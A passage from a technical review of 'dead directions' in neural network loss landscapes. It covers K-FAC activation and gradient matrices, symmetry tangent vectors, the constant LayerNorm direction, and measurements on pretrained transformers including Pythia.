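| $\tfrac12\theta_2^2$ | none (symmetry) | 1/2 |
| $\tfrac12\theta_2^2 + \theta_1^6$ | 3 | 2/3 |
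| $\tfrac12\theta_2^2 + \theta_1^4$ | 2 | 3/4 |

Quadratic approximations can be very accurate for other purposes. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation 90% of the way through training and continued training from there. The approximation predicted the further fall in the loss to within 10% for most or all of the remaining run. This accuracy depends on directions with noticeable curvature, so it is not evidence of the loss's shape along other directions.

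The exact rank does limit the learning coefficient. If $K$ is a smooth function of $d$ weights and $F$ has rank $r$, a smooth change of coordinates turns $K$ into a sum of $r$ squares plus a function $g$ of the other $d - r$ coordinates. The function $g$ has no quadratic terms, and it has no cubic terms because they would make $K$ negative on one side of the minimum. So $g$ grows at most as the fourth power of distance from the minimum.

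For $K$ to stay below $\varepsilon$, each of the $r$ squared coordinates must be smaller than about $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, while the others can always range up to about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and possibly much further. The volume of nearly optimal weights is therefore at most of order $\varepsilon^{r/2}$ and at least of order $\varepsilon^{r/2 + (d-r)/4}$, which gives

$$\frac{r}{2} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{r}{2} + \frac{d-r}{4}.$$

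For the linear network with 100 weights and 64 dead directions, the rank is 36, the limits are 18 and 34, and the exact value is 29. For a network with a million weights and a rank of 100,000, the limits would be 50,000 and 275,000. The value for a regular model of the same size would be 500,000.

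## Can activations and gradients reveal dead directions?

The full Fisher matrix of a large network takes too much computation to decompose, and symmetry directions fill the bottom of its spectrum. Working on one layer at a time makes the problem smaller, but a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its block of the Fisher matrix still has about 350 billion entries. Many of the block's dead directions also appear in two 768-by-768 matrices, one averaged from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs.

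### Splitting a layer's Fisher matrix in two

Take a layer $y = Wx$ and let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output $y$. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $x_j$ and adds the result to $y_i$, so the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight is $g_i x_j$. The gradient for the whole layer is therefore the matrix $g x^T$, and the layer's block of $F$ consists of averages of products of its entries. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces each of these averages with a product of two simpler ones:

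$$\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k\, x_j x_l] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[x_j x_l].$$

With $A = \mathbb{E}[xx^T]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^T]$, this becomes $F \approx A \otimes G$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole matrix $G$. Shirodkar credits the method to James Martens and Roger Grosse, who published it in 2015 for training networks.

The approximation is exact if $g$ is independent of $x$. In a linear network with Gaussian outputs, $g$ is the output noise multiplied by the weights of the later layers, so it doesn't depend on the input. In a nonlinear network, the input affects which later units are active, so the approximation has some error.

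This error matters less for finding dead directions than for approximating $F$. If we change $W$ along $v u^T$, the exact Fisher term is $\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot g)^2 (u \cdot x)^2]$, while K-FAC gives $(v^T G v)(u^T A u)$. When the K-FAC value is zero, either $v \cdot g$ or $u \cdot x$ is zero on essentially every example, so the exact value is zero too.

A layer can have dead directions even when $A$ and $G$ both have full rank. Suppose half the examples have $x = (1,0)$ and a gradient only at the first output, and the other half have $x = (0,1)$ and a gradient only at the second. Both matrices have full rank, but the weight from the first input to the second output is a dead direction because its gradient, $g_2 x_1$, is always zero. ReLU networks can produce this pattern when different units respond to different inputs.

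### Why activations give a stronger guarantee than gradients

Suppose that $u$ is in the kernel of $A$, the set of vectors that $A$ maps to zero. Then the average of $(u \cdot x)^2$ is zero, so $u \cdot x = 0$ on essentially every example. For any vector $v$ and any step size $s$,

$$(W + s\,v u^T)\,x = Wx + s\,v\,(u \cdot x) = Wx.$$

If we keep the other weights fixed, the network's predictions on the data don't change, however large $s$ is.

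A vector $v$ in the kernel of $G$ guarantees less. It satisfies $v \cdot g = 0$ on essentially every example, so a small shift of $y$ along $v$ leaves the predictions unchanged to first order. A larger shift can change them, because $g$ depends on $y$. For example, suppose a network outputs $y^2$ with $y = wx$, and the target is zero. At $w = 0$ the derivative of $y^2$ is zero, so $G = 0$. But with inputs of $\pm 1$, $K = w^4/2$, so $w$ is a dead direction of order 2.

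A dead ReLU is a milder case, because a large enough increase in its bias switches it on. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note the same asymmetry between activations and gradients in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The asymmetry disappears if everything after the layer is linear, because the later layers map every multiple of $v$ to zero.

The ranks $r_A$ and $r_G$ of the two matrices determine how many dead directions K-FAC finds. Each eigenvalue of $A \otimes G$ is the product of an eigenvalue of $A$ and an eigenvalue of $G$, so exactly $r_A r_G$ of them are nonzero. A layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs therefore has

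$$d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}} - r_A\,r_G$$

flat directions. With four inputs, three outputs and ranks of 3 and 2, that is $12 - 6 = 6$. The kernel of $A$ has one dimension and contributes three directions, one for each output. The kernel of $G$ also has one dimension and contributes four, one for each input. One direction belongs to both groups, which gives $3 + 4 - 1 = 6$. The three from the activations are flat at any distance on the data, while the other three may be flat only to first order.

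As long as $u$ stays in the kernel of $A$, multiplying any gradient $g x^T$ by $u$ gives zero, so plain gradient descent leaves $Wu$ at its random initial value. Weight decay shrinks $Wu$ towards zero, since nothing in the loss opposes it. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as one way that weight decay helps generalization. It makes the network ignore variation along $u$ in new inputs, which would otherwise pass through random weights.

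### Dead directions that involve two layers

K-FAC as described here treats each layer separately, so it can't find a direction that is flat only when two layers change together, such as the dead direction of the two-weight network at $(1,1)$. The linear network with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs shows how much K-FAC can miss. The rank of $G$ for the first layer equals the rank of $W_2$, because gradients reach the hidden units through $W_2$, and the rank of $A$ for the second layer equals the rank of $W_1$.

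| Ranks of $W_1$ and $W_2$ | All dead directions | Found in first layer | Found in second layer | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 64 | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| 5 and 2 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |

The number of dead directions K-FAC misses is always the product of the two matrices' ranks. When both matrices have full rank, the dead directions are all changes of basis between the layers, and K-FAC finds none of them. When both have rank 2, it misses only the four changes of basis among the two hidden directions still in use. K-FAC is therefore good at finding unused capacity but poor at finding symmetries in the capacity the network uses.

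Missing those symmetries can be an advantage, because they hide other dead directions at the bottom of the full spectrum. In the last row of the table, however, all 30 directions that K-FAC finds run along the set of optimal weights. Shirodkar's description in *Dead Directions* of what remains after K-FAC as the structure that crosses this set is therefore wrong for individual steps. In the middle row, $K$ rises only if we combine steps in both layers, just as it rises at a dead unit only if the incoming and outgoing weights both change. The kernels of $A$ and $G$ therefore show which part of a layer is unused, but we must combine them across layers to find a direction of finite order.

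### How to run the analysis

For one layer of a trained network, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on a sample of examples and record the vector $x$ that enters the layer each time. If the layer has a bias, append a constant 1 to each $x$.
2. Average $xx^T$ over the sample to get $A$.
3. For each example, draw a label from the model's own predictions, backpropagate, and record $g$. Average $gg^T$ to get $G$.
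4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of both matrices in double precision.
5. Choose a threshold and treat the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below it as candidates.
6. Recompute $u^T A u$ or $v^T G v$ for each candidate on fresh examples.

The appended 1 determines whether to centre the activations, that is, to subtract their mean before forming $A$. Suppose one activation always equals 3. Its diagonal entry in $A$ is 9 without centring, so it looks heavily used, but 0 with centring. As with a constant pixel, the activation's outgoing weights are free to change only if a bias can offset the effect.

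Centring is therefore appropriate only if the layer has a bias. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid having to choose whether to centre by treating the bias as the weight of a constant input. The kernel of the enlarged $A$ then has the same dimension as the kernel of the centred matrix, and each kernel vector includes the bias change that must accompany the weight change.

Shirodkar found such constant activations in a DINOv2 vision transformer fine-tuned on small images. After each LayerNorm, there was a direction along which the activations had a standard deviation of $8 \times 10^{-16}$ around a nonzero mean. An analysis that neither centres the activations nor appends a 1 to them would treat this direction as ordinary. Centring $g$ does not change $G$ if we draw the labels from the model, because $g$ then averages to zero.

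Double precision is necessary because forming $A$ squares the scale of the activations. If the activations vary 100,000 times less along one direction than along the direction where they vary most, the ratio of the two eigenvalues is $10^{-10}$. Single precision has relative errors of about $10^{-7}$, so it can't resolve the smaller eigenvalue. Shirodkar and Narayanan tested a common safeguard for single precision, which adds $10^{-8}$ to every eigenvalue. In a check that ranked networks by width, the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ correlated at 0.10 with the expected order when they used the safeguard, compared with 0.96 in double precision without it.

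Their recipe discards eigenvalues below about $10^{-15}$ of the largest and reports the smallest one that remains. This works for following a direction as it dies, but once the direction is exactly dead, its eigenvalue is discarded and the recipe reports the next one instead. Finding exact zeros therefore also requires counting the eigenvalues below the cut-off.

K-FAC needs fewer examples than the exact Fisher block to avoid false zeros. Consider a layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs, and 1,000 examples with one sampled label each. The exact block has rank at most 1,000 out of 250,000, while $A$ and $G$ can reach their full rank of 500. Estimating small eigenvalues accurately takes more data. Shirodkar and Narayanan recommend at least 100 gradient samples per unit of width, or 50,000 for this layer. Even then, they found that the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ at strongly degenerate weights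 varied between samples by about its own size.

Activations in a real network almost never have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the threshold should depend on how much change in the predictions we can tolerate. Near a perfect fit, a step of size $s$ along $v u^T$ raises $K$ by about

$$\tfrac12\, s^2\,(v^T G v)(u^T A u).$$

With a million examples, a rise in $K$ much smaller than one millionth is practically undetectable. If $v^T G v = 1$ and we care about steps of size 1, a reasonable threshold for the eigenvalues of $A$ is therefore around $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The right threshold also depends on the units' scale. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 0.001 and its outgoing weights by 1,000 preserves the function but shrinks the unit's diagonal entry in the next layer's $A$ by a factor of a million. A small eigenvalue of $A$ therefore shows that a direction is unused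 only if the next layer's weights along it are of ordinary size.

Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same idea to the learning coefficient, measuring it at a chosen loss tolerance instead of in the limit of zero tolerance. With one weight and a loss of $c^2w^2 + w^4$, the two terms are equal at $w = c$, where the loss is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for $c = 0.01$. At tolerances well above that, the quartic term dominates and the direction contributes $\tfrac14$ to the coefficient, as a dead direction of order 2 would. At much smaller tolerances, it contributes the regular value of $\tfrac12$. They leave the choice of tolerance open, but suggest the variation in loss between networks trained from different random seeds as one option.

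### Removing degeneracy to interpret a network

Bushnaq and colleagues proposed this analysis as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, which uses a network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm it has learned. They argued that weights with no effect on the output obscure the structure that computes it, so removing them should make the network easier to interpret. To measure degeneracy in a network that doesn't fit its data perfectly, they replaced the training loss with the mean squared difference between the outputs of the modified and the original network. The original network is always at a minimum of this loss, even if its training stopped early.

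Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of degeneracy, though they don't claim that the list is complete. The first two are linear dependence among a layer's activations (the kernel of $A$) and among the gradients passed back to it (the kernel of $G$). The third is a set of ReLU units that are active on exactly the same examples. On the data, these units behave like linear units with a shared on-off switch, so we can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixture in their outgoing weights, as long as no unit switches on or off as a result. A group of $s$ such units has $s^2$ dead directions instead of the $s$ that come from rescaling. Two attention heads that always attend to the same tokens have a similar freedom, which adds $2d_h^2$ directions, or 8,192 for heads of dimension 64.

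Their "interaction basis" is a new set of coordinates for each layer's activations that removes the first two sources. It takes two steps:

- Rotate and rescale the activations so that $A$ becomes the identity, and drop every direction in which they don't vary.
- Rotate again to diagonalize a second matrix, which measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to each activation direction, and drop every direction with no effect.

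The basis uses both matrices, so it doesn't change if we rescale a layer's activations and compensate in the next weights. In a linear network, each new coordinate affects only one coordinate of the next layer, a simplification that interpretability researchers want. The basis doesn't remove the degeneracy from ReLU units that fire together, because neither $A$ nor $G$ contains a degeneracy that involves changing two layers at once. The derivation also makes the K-FAC assumptions that activations and gradients are independent and that layers can be treated separately.

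Bushnaq and colleagues report that a companion study from 2024 tested a variant of the basis, which gave sparse, modular and interpretable representations of toy models but was much less useful on large language models. This result is evidence against the idea that removing these two degeneracies is enough to make a large network interpretable. It doesn't affect the method's validity for finding unused directions, which is what Shirodkar's 2026 papers use the same two matrices for.

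### Detecting and counting dead directions

In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan turn the two matrices into three numbers for each layer:

- The smallest singular value of the activation matrix, whose rows are the activations on each example. Its square, divided by the number of examples, is the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ for the next layer.
- The smallest positive eigenvalue of $G$.
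- The log-volume of $G$, which is the sum of the logarithms of its positive eigenvalues.

All three take much less computation than estimating the learning coefficient by sampling.

The first detection test used two-layer linear networks with ten inputs and five outputs. Hidden widths ranged from 2 to 5, and each was paired with every target rank from 1 up to that width, giving 14 cases. In ten of them, the hidden layer was wider than the target's rank, so at least one hidden direction was superfluous. The smallest positive eigenvalue of $G$ at the hidden layer was about 246 times lower when a dead direction was present, while at the output layer it changed by at most 0.3%.

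The stability at the output is expected, because the gradient there is the residual, whose variance hardly depends on the hidden layer's spare capacity. The algebra of $W_2$ predicts the drop at the hidden layer, and training started from weights whose dead directions were already aligned across the layers. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation works where we know the answer in advance. It doesn't provide a test for an arbitrary network, where we have no matching network without a dead direction for comparison. A ratio of 246 isn't decisive by itself either, since neighbouring Fisher eigenvalues differ by factors of up to about 200 even in the regular polynomial model.

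To count dead directions, Shirodkar and Narayanan used deeper linear networks in which every weight matrix starts out diagonal. Active coordinates have weight 1, and $r$ superfluous coordinates have a smaller weight $t$, which training reduces. In a network with $L$ layers, a gradient propagating back to layer $\ell$ passes through $L - \ell$ matrices, each of which multiplies the gradient's superfluous entries by $t$. The $r$ corresponding eigenvalues of $G$ therefore all shrink as $t^{2(L-\ell)}$. As a result, the log-volume falls $r$ times as fast as it would with one superfluous coordinate, but the smallest eigenvalue falls at the same rate whatever $r$ is.

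They tested this in seven configurations with four to eight layers and widths of 20 or 50. The slope of the log-volume, divided by its slope for $r = 1$, was:

| Superfluous coordinates $r$ | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.96 ± 0.09 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.13 ± 0.51 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.97 ± 0.65 |

The averages match the prediction well, but individual measurements vary too much for a single one to reliably distinguish three superfluous coordinates from four. The averages exclude an eighth configuration, which failed because its superfluous coordinates started too close to the noise level.

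The method also depends on conditions that an ordinary network won't meet. It needs the slope for one dead direction as a reference. It also assumes that the eigenvalues for all dead directions fall at the same rate, because one eigenvalue that falls as $t^4$ changes the log-volume as much as two that fall as $t^2$. In the networks tested, we could also find the number of dead directions by counting the small eigenvalues of $G$. These counts are of directions in the layer's output, not in weight space. In a layer of width 20, one such direction corresponds to 20 dead directions among the incoming weights.

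### Do activations and gradients shrink together?

In the diagonal networks, each layer multiplies the activations along a superfluous coordinate by $t$, so after $\ell$ layers they shrink as $t^{\ell}$. Activations and gradients along that coordinate therefore shrink together as training approaches the singular minimum. Shirodkar and Narayanan prove that, under an alignment assumption, the rank correlation between the smallest singular value of the activations and the smallest positive eigenvalue of $G$ approaches 1. If this were true in general, we could estimate how degenerate the gradients are from the activations alone, without a large eigendecomposition.

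They also describe the eigenvalue of $G$ as proportional to the squared singular value, but by their own exponents this holds only at the network's midpoint. After the first of four layers, for example, the eigenvalue falls as $t^6$ and the squared singular value as $t^2$.

They measured the correlation during training in four settings. In the parity task, a network has to output the product of three of its 30 inputs, each 1 or −1. In the other nonlinear task, a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 97.

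| Network and training | Learned the task? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear, noiseless gradient descent | yes | 1.00 |
| Parity network, SGD with squared error | yes | 0.83 ± 0.13 |
| Transformer, SGD with squared error | no | 0.85 ± 0.01 |
| Transformer, AdamW with cross-entropy | yes | 0.75 ± 0.11 |

The highest correlation among the nonlinear networks comes from one that never learned its task. Its smallest singular value fell by 28 orders of magnitude, which Shirodkar and Narayanan call a degenerate collapse. Any two quantities that keep falling during training have a high rank correlation, even if they measure different things. A factor common to all eigenvalues of $G$ can affect a rank correlation if it changes during training, as the size of the residuals does. Shirodkar and Narayanan argue that a common factor can't, but this holds only if the factor is constant.

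Their comparison with random directions is a better test. They took the direction $u$ with the smallest activations and correlated its singular value with $u^T G u$. In the parity network the correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.05 for a random direction, which is good evidence that a specific direction was dying in both matrices. In the transformer trained with AdamW, the figures were 0.79 and 0.44, so much of the correlation isn't specific to the dead direction. One likely reason is that all of $G$ shrinks as a classifier becomes more certain. They don't report this comparison for the transformer that failed to learn.

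The correlation also depends on the phase of training and on which singular values are included. In the parity network, it fell to 0.23 after the singular value had reached its minimum. Excluding singular values below the rounding floor lowered the correlation from 0.83 to 0.72 for the parity network and from 0.85 to 0.68 for the transformer that didn't learn. Some of the original correlation therefore comes from values too small to compute accurately.

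In another experiment, Shirodkar and Narayanan found that the relationship sometimes reversed in a toy model that compresses several features into fewer hidden dimensions. They trained the model with Adam and compared $G$ with the smallest singular value of the weight matrix. The correlation was about 0.85 when 90% of the inputs were zero, but −0.43 and −0.68 in two versions of the model when only 5% were. They attribute the negative correlations to the network still forming features instead of discarding directions. In a separate run, the smallest singular value of the activations rose eightfold during a sudden reorganization of the features, while the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ fell 540-fold.

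### When dead directions don't line up

The theorem's alignment assumption is that each layer maps the dying direction of its input to the dying direction of its output, without mixing it with directions still in use. This alignment can arise in a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. In this network, $A$ for the second layer is $W_1W_1^T$, and $G$ for the first is proportional to $W_2^TW_2$. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $W_1W_1^T - W_2^TW_2$ constant. If the difference starts at zero, $A$ and $G$ have the same eigenvectors and proportional eigenvalues throughout training, which explains the correlation of exactly 1 in the linear experiment.

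If the layers aren't balanced in this way, $A$ and $G$ can have different numbers of dead directions, even at a perfect fit. In the linear network with five hidden units, suppose again that $W_1$ has rank 5 and $W_2$ has rank 2. The hidden activations vary in all five directions, so $A$ has full rank, while $G$ has three dead directions. This contradicts Shirodkar and Narayanan's argument that the two matrices lose rank together at a singular minimum, whatever optimizer reached it. A full-rank $A$ therefore isn't enough to rule out dead directions in a layer.

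Shirodkar and Narayanan acknowledge that random initialization typically violates the alignment assumption. Adam also violates it, because it rescales each weight separately, which doesn't respect the network's symmetries. For networks trained with Adam, they don't apply their predicted rates and rely only on the weaker claim about correlation.

In a trained network, a dead direction can also be spread over many hidden units, so that no single unit looks dead. Shirodkar trained a small vision transformer from scratch on 100 classes of images. On a scale where 1 means the dead directions coincide with individual units and 0 means they are fully spread out, one set of runs scored 0.07. An analysis that checks units one by one can miss these directions or mismeasure them. In a language-style transformer with GELU units, following a single coordinate gave an order of about 1.3 where the correct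 value was 2. Eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$ can point in any direction, so they don't have this problem.

*Measuring Dead Directions* therefore no longer requires the dead direction to be the same coordinate in every layer. For each layer, Shirodkar uses whichever of $A$ and $G$ separates the dead direction more clearly. At the first layer this has to be $G$, because $A$ depends only on the data, and at the last layer it has to be $A$. Where neither matrix separates the direction, he carries it over from a neighbouring layer using the derivatives of the layer between them. He then combines the directions from each layer into one direction through the whole network. The method still requires a direction that stands out from the rest. In a deep transformer trained with the standard Muon optimizer, the small eigenvalues belonged to a diffuse group of directions, and he could not isolate one with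 a clear order.

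## When can a dead direction be read from the weights alone?

Searching $F$, $A$ or $G$ for dead directions requires running the network on data. But we can find some dead directions from the weights alone, because moving along them leaves the predictions unchanged to first order on every input. Most of these directions come from symmetries. LayerNorm adds others, which we can calculate from its scale and bias parameters.

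### Tangent vectors of symmetries

A continuous symmetry traces a path through the current weights, and the derivative of that path is a dead direction, the symmetry's tangent vector. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$. Rescaling gives the path $(cw, cb, v/c)$, and its derivative at $c = 1$ is

$$(w,\; b,\; -v).$$

For example, the unit $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2)$ has the tangent vector $(3, 4, -2)$. Adding $s$ times this vector to the weights multiplies the output for every input by $(1+s)(1-s) = 1 - s^2$. With $s = 0.01$, the output changes by one part in 10,000.

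The other symmetries work the same way. In the table, $M$ is any $d_h \times d_h$ matrix, where $d_h$ is the dimension of an attention head.

| Symmetry | Weights that change | Tangent vector |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | $w$, $b$, $v$ | $(w, b, -v)$ |
| Shifting all logits | Output matrix | The same vector $u$ in every row |
| Query–key change of basis | $W_Q$, $W_K$ | $(W_Q M,\; -W_K M^T)$ |
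| Value–output change of basis | $W_V$, $W_O$ | $(W_V M,\; -M W_O)$ |
| Rescaling a LayerNorm coordinate | Scale $\gamma_i$, bias $\beta_i$, column $i$ of the next matrix | $(\gamma_i,\; \beta_i,\; -\text{column } i)$ |

With rotary encoding, $M$ can only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates. For the last row, Shirodkar changes only $\gamma_i$ and the column. This change alone is exact only if $\beta_i = 0$.

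We can use these vectors to check whether a candidate direction from another method is a known symmetry. We subtract the part of the candidate that lies in their span, and if little remains, the candidate is a known symmetry. The vectors aren't generally perpendicular, so we find that part with a least-squares fit rather than by projecting onto each vector separately.

However, tangent vectors can vanish where the weights are most degenerate. In the two-weight network, the tangent vector is $(a, -b)$, which is zero at the origin even though every direction is dead there. In the linear network with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs, the changes of basis give 25 tangent vectors, $(M W_1, -W_2 M)$, which are linearly independent when both matrices have full rank. When both have rank 2, only 16 are independent, but the network has 64 dead directions.

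We can also read the other dead directions from the kernels of the weight matrices. If $W_2 v = 0$, adding $v a^T$ to $W_1$ for any $a$ leaves the product $W_2 W_1$ unchanged.

A nonlinearity between two matrices usually prevents this shortcut, but attention without rotary encoding has no nonlinearity between $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If $W_K c = 0$ for some vector $c$, adding $b c^T$ to $W_Q$ leaves every attention score unchanged for any $b$. We can also recognize a hidden unit with zero outgoing weights, or two units with identical incoming weights and biases, without running the network. But whether a ReLU is inactive on all the data also depends on the inputs.

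### The direction that LayerNorm holds constant

LayerNorm subtracts from each token's vector the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry $z_i$ of the result by a learned scale and adds a learned bias:

$$y_i = \gamma_i z_i + \beta_i.$$

Subtracting the mean forces the $z_i$ to sum to zero. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes this step as a projection onto the hyperplane perpendicular to the vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. If no $\gamma_i$ is zero, we can divide each output by its scale and add up the results:

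$$\sum_i \frac{y_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i z_i + \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i}.$$

The right-hand side contains no activations, so the component of LayerNorm's output along the direction $\gamma^{-1} = (1/\gamma_1, \dots, 1/\gamma_d)$ is the same for every input. This is the central result of *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, where Shirodkar and Narayanan use it as a test for trained models.

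For $\gamma = (1, 2, 4)$, the inverse is $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$, which points along $(4, 2, 1)$. Take the input $(1, 2, 6)$. Its mean is 3, so subtracting the mean leaves $(-2, -1, 3)$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and the bias is zero, the output is $(-2, -2, 12)/\sigma$, and

$$4 \cdot (-2) + 2 \cdot (-2) + 1 \cdot 12 = 0.$$

With the bias $\beta = (0.5, 0, 1)$, the combination $4y_1 + 2y_2 + y_3$ equals 3 instead of 0, again for every input.

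The value of $\sigma$ doesn't matter, because it only divides a sum that is already zero. Shirodkar points out that the result also applies to implementations, which add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If some $\gamma_i$ is exactly zero, the $i$-th output always equals $\beta_i$, and the constant direction is the $i$-th coordinate axis.

The geometry was known before 2026. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) describes how the scale stretches and tilts the hyperplane of normalized vectors. The normal of the tilted hyperplane is $\gamma^{-1}$. Shirodkar and Narayanan say that SliceGPT, a method for compressing language models, had already used the case where every $\gamma_i$ is 1.

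### Why RMSNorm has no such direction

RMSNorm, which many recent language models use instead of LayerNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by $\gamma_i$, without subtracting the mean. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the division as a projection onto a sphere. This projection restricts the output to a curved surface but doesn't hold any linear combination of the entries constant.

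To rule out a formula like $\gamma^{-1}$ for RMSNorm, one input distribution is enough, provided that the output varies in every direction. Shirodkar uses an input that is equally likely to be any of the $2d$ vectors with a single nonzero entry of 1 or $-1$. For $d = 3$ and $\gamma = (1, 2, 4)$, the root mean square of each input is $1/\sqrt3$, so the possible outputs are

$$(\pm\sqrt3, 0, 0), \qquad (0, \pm 2\sqrt3, 0), \qquad (0, 0, \pm 4\sqrt3).$$

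The three coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1, 4 and 16. The variance along $(4, 2, 1)$, scaled to length 1, is $48/21 \approx 2.3$, and no direction has a variance below 1.

The counterexample rules out a direction that $\gamma$ alone determines for all inputs. An RMSNorm model's activations can still be constant in some direction on its actual data, but finding that direction requires running the model. A zero in $\gamma$ also makes the corresponding output coordinate constant, as in LayerNorm.

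### From activations to weights

The vector $\gamma^{-1}$ is a direction in activation space, and a dead direction is one in weight space. Suppose that the layer after the norm computes $Wy + c$, and write $u = \gamma^{-1}$. Adding $s\,a u^T$ to $W$, for any vector $a$, changes the layer's output by

$$s\,a\,(u \cdot y) = s\,(u \cdot \beta)\,a.$$

This shift is the same for every input, but it isn't zero unless $u \cdot \beta = 0$. To cancel it, we subtract $s\,(u \cdot \beta)\,a$ from the bias $c$. The exact dead direction is therefore the pair

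$$\big(a u^T,\; -(u \cdot \beta)\,a\big).$$

Moving any distance along this direction leaves every prediction unchanged, so it is a symmetry direction. In the example, we can add $(4, 2, 1)$ to any row of $W$ if we lower the corresponding bias by 3. The layer has one such direction for each of its outputs.

If the next layer has no bias, changing $W$ along $a u^T$ has the same effect as giving it one. With the example's values and Gaussian outputs of variance 1, adding $s(4, 2, 1)$ to the weights of a single final output shifts that output by $3s$. Then $K = 9s^2/2$ and the direction is regular. There are three exceptions:

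- The product $u \cdot \beta$ is zero, as it is in models whose LayerNorm has no bias.
- Later layers ignore the shift. For example, without rotary encoding, adding the same vector to all of a head's keys doesn't change its attention.
- LayerNorm's own bias can compensate. If $W\delta = -(u \cdot \beta)\,a$ for some vector $\delta$, changing $\beta$ along $\delta$ cancels the shift to first order.

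The last exception covers only those $a$ that $W$ can produce. Many language models have no bias in their output layer. If such a model has 768-dimensional vectors and 50,257 possible tokens, $a$ must lie in a space of at most 768 dimensions, instead of 50,257. If a norm feeds several matrices, the same $\delta$ has to work for all of them.

The bias also explains a contradiction between two of Shirodkar's papers. The abstract of the LayerNorm paper says $\gamma^{-1}$ induces a dead direction in weight space, while the revised *Dead Directions* assigns the corresponding direction KL order 1 and concludes that it isn't dead. Order 1 is correct if only $W$ changes, $u \cdot \beta \neq 0$, and the shift affects the predictions. With the bias correction, the direction has no finite order, so it is dead under the paper's definition.

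### The test on 14 pretrained models

Shirodkar and Narayanan compared $\gamma^{-1}$ with measured activations in 14 pretrained transformers with 160 million to 35 billion parameters. They ran each model on a small sample, such as 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text or 32 images, and recorded the activations after the final norm. They then computed the covariance of these activations in double precision and found the direction with the least variance.

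In all nine LayerNorm models, the cosine between this direction and $\gamma^{-1}$ was at least 0.9999 in absolute value. In the five RMSNorm models it was between 0.004 and 0.097. The two highest values came from Gemma 4 models and were about four and seven times the typical cosine between random vectors of that length. The two directions are therefore weakly related in those models, but far from matching.

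According to the abstract, the match holds at random initialization, but the published table of cosines describes trained checkpoints. Trained checkpoints provide a better test, because each $\gamma_i$ normally starts at 1, so that $\gamma^{-1}$ is initially just the uniform vector $(1, \dots, 1)$. In six of the nine LayerNorm models, $\gamma^{-1}$ still had a cosine of at least 0.93 with the uniform vector after training. The other three, all vision transformers, are more informative:

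| Model | Cosine of $\gamma^{-1}$ with the uniform vector | Notable feature of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-base | 0.54 | One slightly negative coordinate |
| DINOv3-ViT-L | 0.04 | A coordinate of exactly zero |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.007 | Widely spread values |

In all three, the measured direction matched the one calculated from $\gamma$, not the uniform vector. Replacing real images with random noise changed the cosine by less than $10^{-6}$ in the five vision transformers tested.

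This experiment checks an algebraic identity numerically. The identity holds for every LayerNorm network, so a mismatch would indicate an error in the code, insufficient precision, or a second direction without variance. The match does show that none of the nine models had a second such direction that displaced $\gamma^{-1}$ at the final norm.

In ViT-B/16, the cosine fell from 1.000 to 0.54 when the activations were not centred by subtracting their mean, because $\beta$ has a cosine of 0.24 with $\gamma^{-1}$. In the other 13 models, the cosine between $\beta$ and $\gamma^{-1}$ was at most 0.05, and centring made little difference.

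Shirodkar and Narayanan also propose using the direction $\gamma^{-1}$ to tell from the parameters alone whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. But both norms have a vector $\gamma$, so we can compute $\gamma^{-1}$ for either. To find out whether the activations are constant along it, we need the architecture's description or a run of the model.

### What changed when the Pythia models were trained?

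Shirodkar and Narayanan also used $\gamma^{-1}$ to compare networks before and after training. In each attention block, they took the matrix $A$ of the normalized activations that feed the queries, keys and values. They divided its smallest eigenvalue by $u^T A u$, where $u$ is now $\gamma^{-1}$ scaled to length 1, and reported

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}(A)}{u^T A u}.$$

If $u$ is the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, $\Delta = 0$. If some other direction has a far smaller one, $\Delta$ is close to 1. They measured it in five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with LayerNorm, and in six RMSNorm models:

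| Models | $\Delta$ before training | $\Delta$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.232 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M | −0.010 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-410M | −0.025 | 1.000 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.015 | 1.000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.016 | 1.000 |
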